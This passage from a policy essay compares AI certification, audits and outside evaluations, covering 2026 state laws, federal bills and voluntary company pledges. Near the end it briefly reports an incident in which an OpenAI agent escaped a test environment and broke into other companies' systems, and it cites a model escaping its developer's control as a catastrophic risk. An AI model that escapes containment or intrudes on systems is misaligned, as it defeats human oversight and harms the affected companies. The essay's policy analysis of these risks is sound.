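| Procurement | Certification | A buyer can check a certificate in minutes |
| Insurance | Either | Certificates are cheap to check, but failure rates are more useful for setting prices |
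| Reputation | Evaluation | Customers can compare scores |
| Voluntary promise | Evaluation, and lately audits | Developers mostly promise outside scrutiny of their newest models |

Legal duties reach the companies that most need checking, because a company that expects to fail cannot opt out. In the EU, the maker of a mammogram reader like Vara's must get a certificate from a notified body. Developers of general-purpose models face a weaker obligation to use outside testers, because it comes from a code of practice that they choose to sign. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profit groups complained that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

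A legal benefit attracts companies that expect to pass. In Europe, the main benefit is the presumption of conformity. Connecticut will let some companies use a verification as evidence in civil cases. Suppose a verification costs $300,000 a year and cuts a company's payouts for injury claims by a tenth. It is worth buying for a company that would otherwise pay out $5 million a year, because it saves $500,000, but not for one that would pay out $1 million and save only $100,000.

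The risk of lawsuits can also discourage testing. An injured patient may be able to use an evaluator's report of a flaw to show that the maker knew about the danger. Certification carries less of this risk because a certificate lists no flaws and the audit report behind it is usually confidential, though a court might order the company to produce the report.

Buyers with many suppliers tend to ask for certificates. Since 2014, the British government has required firms bidding for certain contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic certificate in computer security. Demand from business customers probably explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that no law required. Evaluations are harder to write into a contract. A large health service could insist that a triage tool miss fewer than 5% of urgent patients in a test on the service's own records, but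 a small clinic would lack the records and bargaining power to do this.

Insurers have supported both certification and outside evaluation. In the 1890s, when electric lighting was new and a common worry, American fire insurers helped pay for the laboratory that became UL Solutions. Car insurers fund IIHS, which runs crash tests and compares crash rates. An insurer that covers a medical chatbot needs to know how often it will cause a claim, so a measured error rate should be more useful than a certificate for good management. But insurers have few past claims to compare with those error rates, and the developer may replace the model before the policy comes up for renewal.

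Concern for their reputation encourages companies to accept outside evaluation when customers can compare results, as they could when Euro NCAP began scoring emergency braking. This incentive works poorly when each company decides what to publish. For example, Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so customers cannot tell whether those companies have bad results or just dislike publicity.

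### What the state laws of 2026 require

Four American states passed laws in 2026 on AI audits or on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to verify AI systems. Only Illinois requires AI developers to undergo an assessment.

| Law | What is mandatory | Who approves evaluators | Standards in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer, from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses an auditor that meets the law's conditions | "Generally accepted auditing standards", none by name |
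| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nothing for developers; the state must run a pilot | The state's consumer protection commissioner, for up to five IVOs | Each IVO proposes its own and can show how they fit guidance from bodies such as NIST, ISO or IEEE |
| California SB 813 | Nothing for developers; a state agency must set rules for IVOs by 1 January 2028 | The Government Operations Agency | None by name; the agency must consider existing ones |
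| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The Government Operations Agency keeps the registry | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing for developers; a state commission studies IVOs | Nobody | None |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The requirement covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the first state law to require such audits.

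Each developer writes and publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model's abilities could be dangerous. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test the model.

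Suppose a developer promises to test each new model on tasks related to biological weapons and to delay the release of any model that completes 60% of them. An auditor would check that staff ran the test and respected the limit. If the testers prompted a dangerous model badly and it completed only 40% of the tasks, the developer could release it and still get a good audit report. The first compulsory audit of American frontier developers is therefore more like certification to ISO/IEC 42001 than an evaluation by METR.

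The law encourages outside evaluation indirectly. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, and few companies will want to report that none did.

Developers choose and pay their auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. It would first have to publish the strict auditor's report, which the law requires within 30 days, and explain any redactions.

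According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A published report of serious failings may well cost such a company more than the fine.

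Connecticut offers companies a reward instead. HB 5222 became Public Act 26-100 in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy, and its pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The legislature's research office, OLR (2026), says each organization applying to be an IVO must state which harms it wants to prevent, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that risk. The state only approves or rejects these proposals, although Kalkar and colleagues call them state-set standards. Two approved IVOs could define acceptable risk differently for the same product, and its maker could then pick the more lenient one.

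A company can use its verification as evidence when someone sues it for personal injury or property damage of a kind that the IVO's approved programme covers. The maker of an AI hospital assistant could use it if a patient sued over a wrong dose, but not over leaked records. The company loses this benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required. It also cannot use the verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

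The commissioner can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict even though their clients might prefer leniency.

Connecticut has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then it should know how many companies took part, but probably not whether verification made products safer or changed the outcome of lawsuits, which often take years.

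California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives companies less reason to take part. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Government Operations Agency must decide how to designate IVOs and when to suspend them, and applicants tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

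An earlier draft, from 2025, gave certified developers an affirmative defence against certain claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They could have escaped liability even if the injured person proved the rest of the case. Dropping the defence removed the best commercial reason to seek certification, but it was sensible because nobody knew how strict the certifiers would be, and injured people would have borne the consequences of the certifiers' mistakes.

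SB 813 establishes a way to recognise organisations that could do third-party evaluations of AI, though the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as establishing the evaluations themselves. AB 1405, a companion law, requires AI auditors to register with the state. A hospital could use that registry to find an auditor, but registration alone doesn't prove competence.

### Three bills in Congress

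Many voters would accept stricter rules than these. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if the standards slowed AI development.

On 4 December 2026, three serious federal proposals were under consideration, but none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

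| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main pressure on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | IVOs | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | IVOs | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against others |

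Any of these bills would give evaluators more influence than the Illinois law does, because the government could stop a model after a bad result. They would also move the United States closer to the European system for medical devices, which requires makers to get a certificate before selling.

People disagree about whether to use IVOs or government testers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued for IVOs in a statement that Capitol Releases published about an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. He said that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that the government should rely on a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But competition makes verifiers better only if their customers want strict ones, and developers may prefer lenient ones. Freedman's proposal therefore depends on holding verifiers accountable, for example by having a regulator withdraw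 a verifier's licence after a preventable disaster. Such disasters are rare, so a poor verifier could stay in business for years.

Government evaluators don't have to please clients, but they answer to political superiors, and the government would have to compete for testers with AI companies that can pay far more. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and the only bipartisan one. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, during which developers could release several new models. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

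None of the bills would override stronger state laws, though as recently as June a federal discussion draft would have overridden some of them. The Illinois audits would continue under these bills. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal requirement that the state has designated as equivalent. The sponsors have little time, since any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

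### What companies have promised

Companies can move faster than legislatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* added that the government was considering giving the agreement legal force.

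The agreement had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

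Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor at least a month before it has to finish writing its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract long before anyone has examined a model.

Also in September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators in their laboratories with access like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promise to growing public and political pressure. Both companies began acting on it within about two months. No state or federal law has given outsiders access to frontier developers as quickly.

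But disputes soon arose over what the evaluators may publish, which Kalkar and colleagues see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also report doubts about whether evaluators will get enough information and time to produce strong findings. The Illinois law requires an unfavourable audit report to be published within 30 days, whereas an evaluator inside a laboratory has only the rights in its contract.

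The international promises are looser still. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model without breaking its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had accepted outside audits under the White House agreement.

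In a letter to Senate leaders that September, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups called the companies' commitments a step forward, but said they will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked Congress to make independent audits compulsory. Voluntary schemes can prepare the way for such a law, much as Euro NCAP's ratings preceded the rules on emergency braking. If METR can work inside Anthropic for a year without leaking a trade secret, other developers will find it harder to argue that a law requiring such access is impractical.

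### Should frontier developers come first?

Most of these laws, bills and promises concern a handful of companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on frontier models and the most severe harms. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a type listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. An AI hospital assistant that gave 60 patients the wrong dose over a year would normally fall outside this definition.

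Kalkar and colleagues object that developers' priorities have shaped what evaluators study. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold much like the one in Illinois. Meanwhile, in a survey from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need evidence about their own uses. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a model catches dangerous prescriptions on its wards and whether nurses notice the warnings. It learns little about either from a test showing that the model refuses to help make a virus.

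An evaluator of a hospital's AI model needs information from both the hospital, which has the patients and the records, and the developer, which knows how it built the model and what it changed in the last update. That information can be hard to get. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to supply data for an automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide them in credible, complete and timely form, which hampered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want laws that require developers to share such information with the evaluators of products that use their models.

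The proposal does not call for an independent verification organization (IVO) for every use. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need outside verification. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which uses need it, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether an existing regulator can already assess the system.

European law places some duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Uuk reports that from 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, and notify an authority of the results. Emergency triage is one of the high-risk uses, so a public hospital would have to do this for its triage tool. But the hospital does the assessment itself. To find out how often the tool misses patients over 80, it must rely on the maker's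 figures or pay for a test.

Supporters of the frontier laws can reasonably reply that a hospital can switch off a bad triage tool, but nobody can recall a virus. The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate pointed to a series of incidents involving AI agents over the summer. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Evaluators are also scarce, and a small number of them could examine every frontier developer but not every hospital. When a developer fixes a dangerous flaw in a model, every product that runs on the new version also benefits.

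Comparing expected deaths does not settle whether attacks involving AI or ordinary AI errors are more urgent, because no evaluator can yet tell a 1% yearly chance of an attack from a 5% one. If AI errors killed one extra patient a year in each of 300 hospitals, the toll would be 300 deaths a year. The expected toll from an attack that killed 10,000 people would be 100 deaths a year at a 1% chance and 500 at a 5% chance.

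The reply is a good reason to make audits compulsory for frontier developers first, but a poor reason to make hospitals wait. The two kinds of work compete for money and people who understand machine learning, but they also need quite different specialists. For example, a virologist who tests models for knowledge of weapons is not the right person to study how nurses use a triage tool.

The objection also applies to some of the laws more than others. Connecticut's pilot covers personal injury and breaches of privacy, and California's criteria for IVOs refer to AI systems in operation as well as models. An organisation that evaluates hospital software could apply in either state. It would have trouble finding clients, since no maker has to hire it and the legal benefits are modest.

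Hospitals could supply the missing incentive for outside evaluation by refusing to buy untested tools. Few could pay for a thorough evaluation alone, but 20 hospitals contributing $25,000 each would have $500,000 to test a tool on their own patients' records. They could choose the evaluator and publish the result, and a maker that wanted all 20 contracts would have a strong reason to cooperate.
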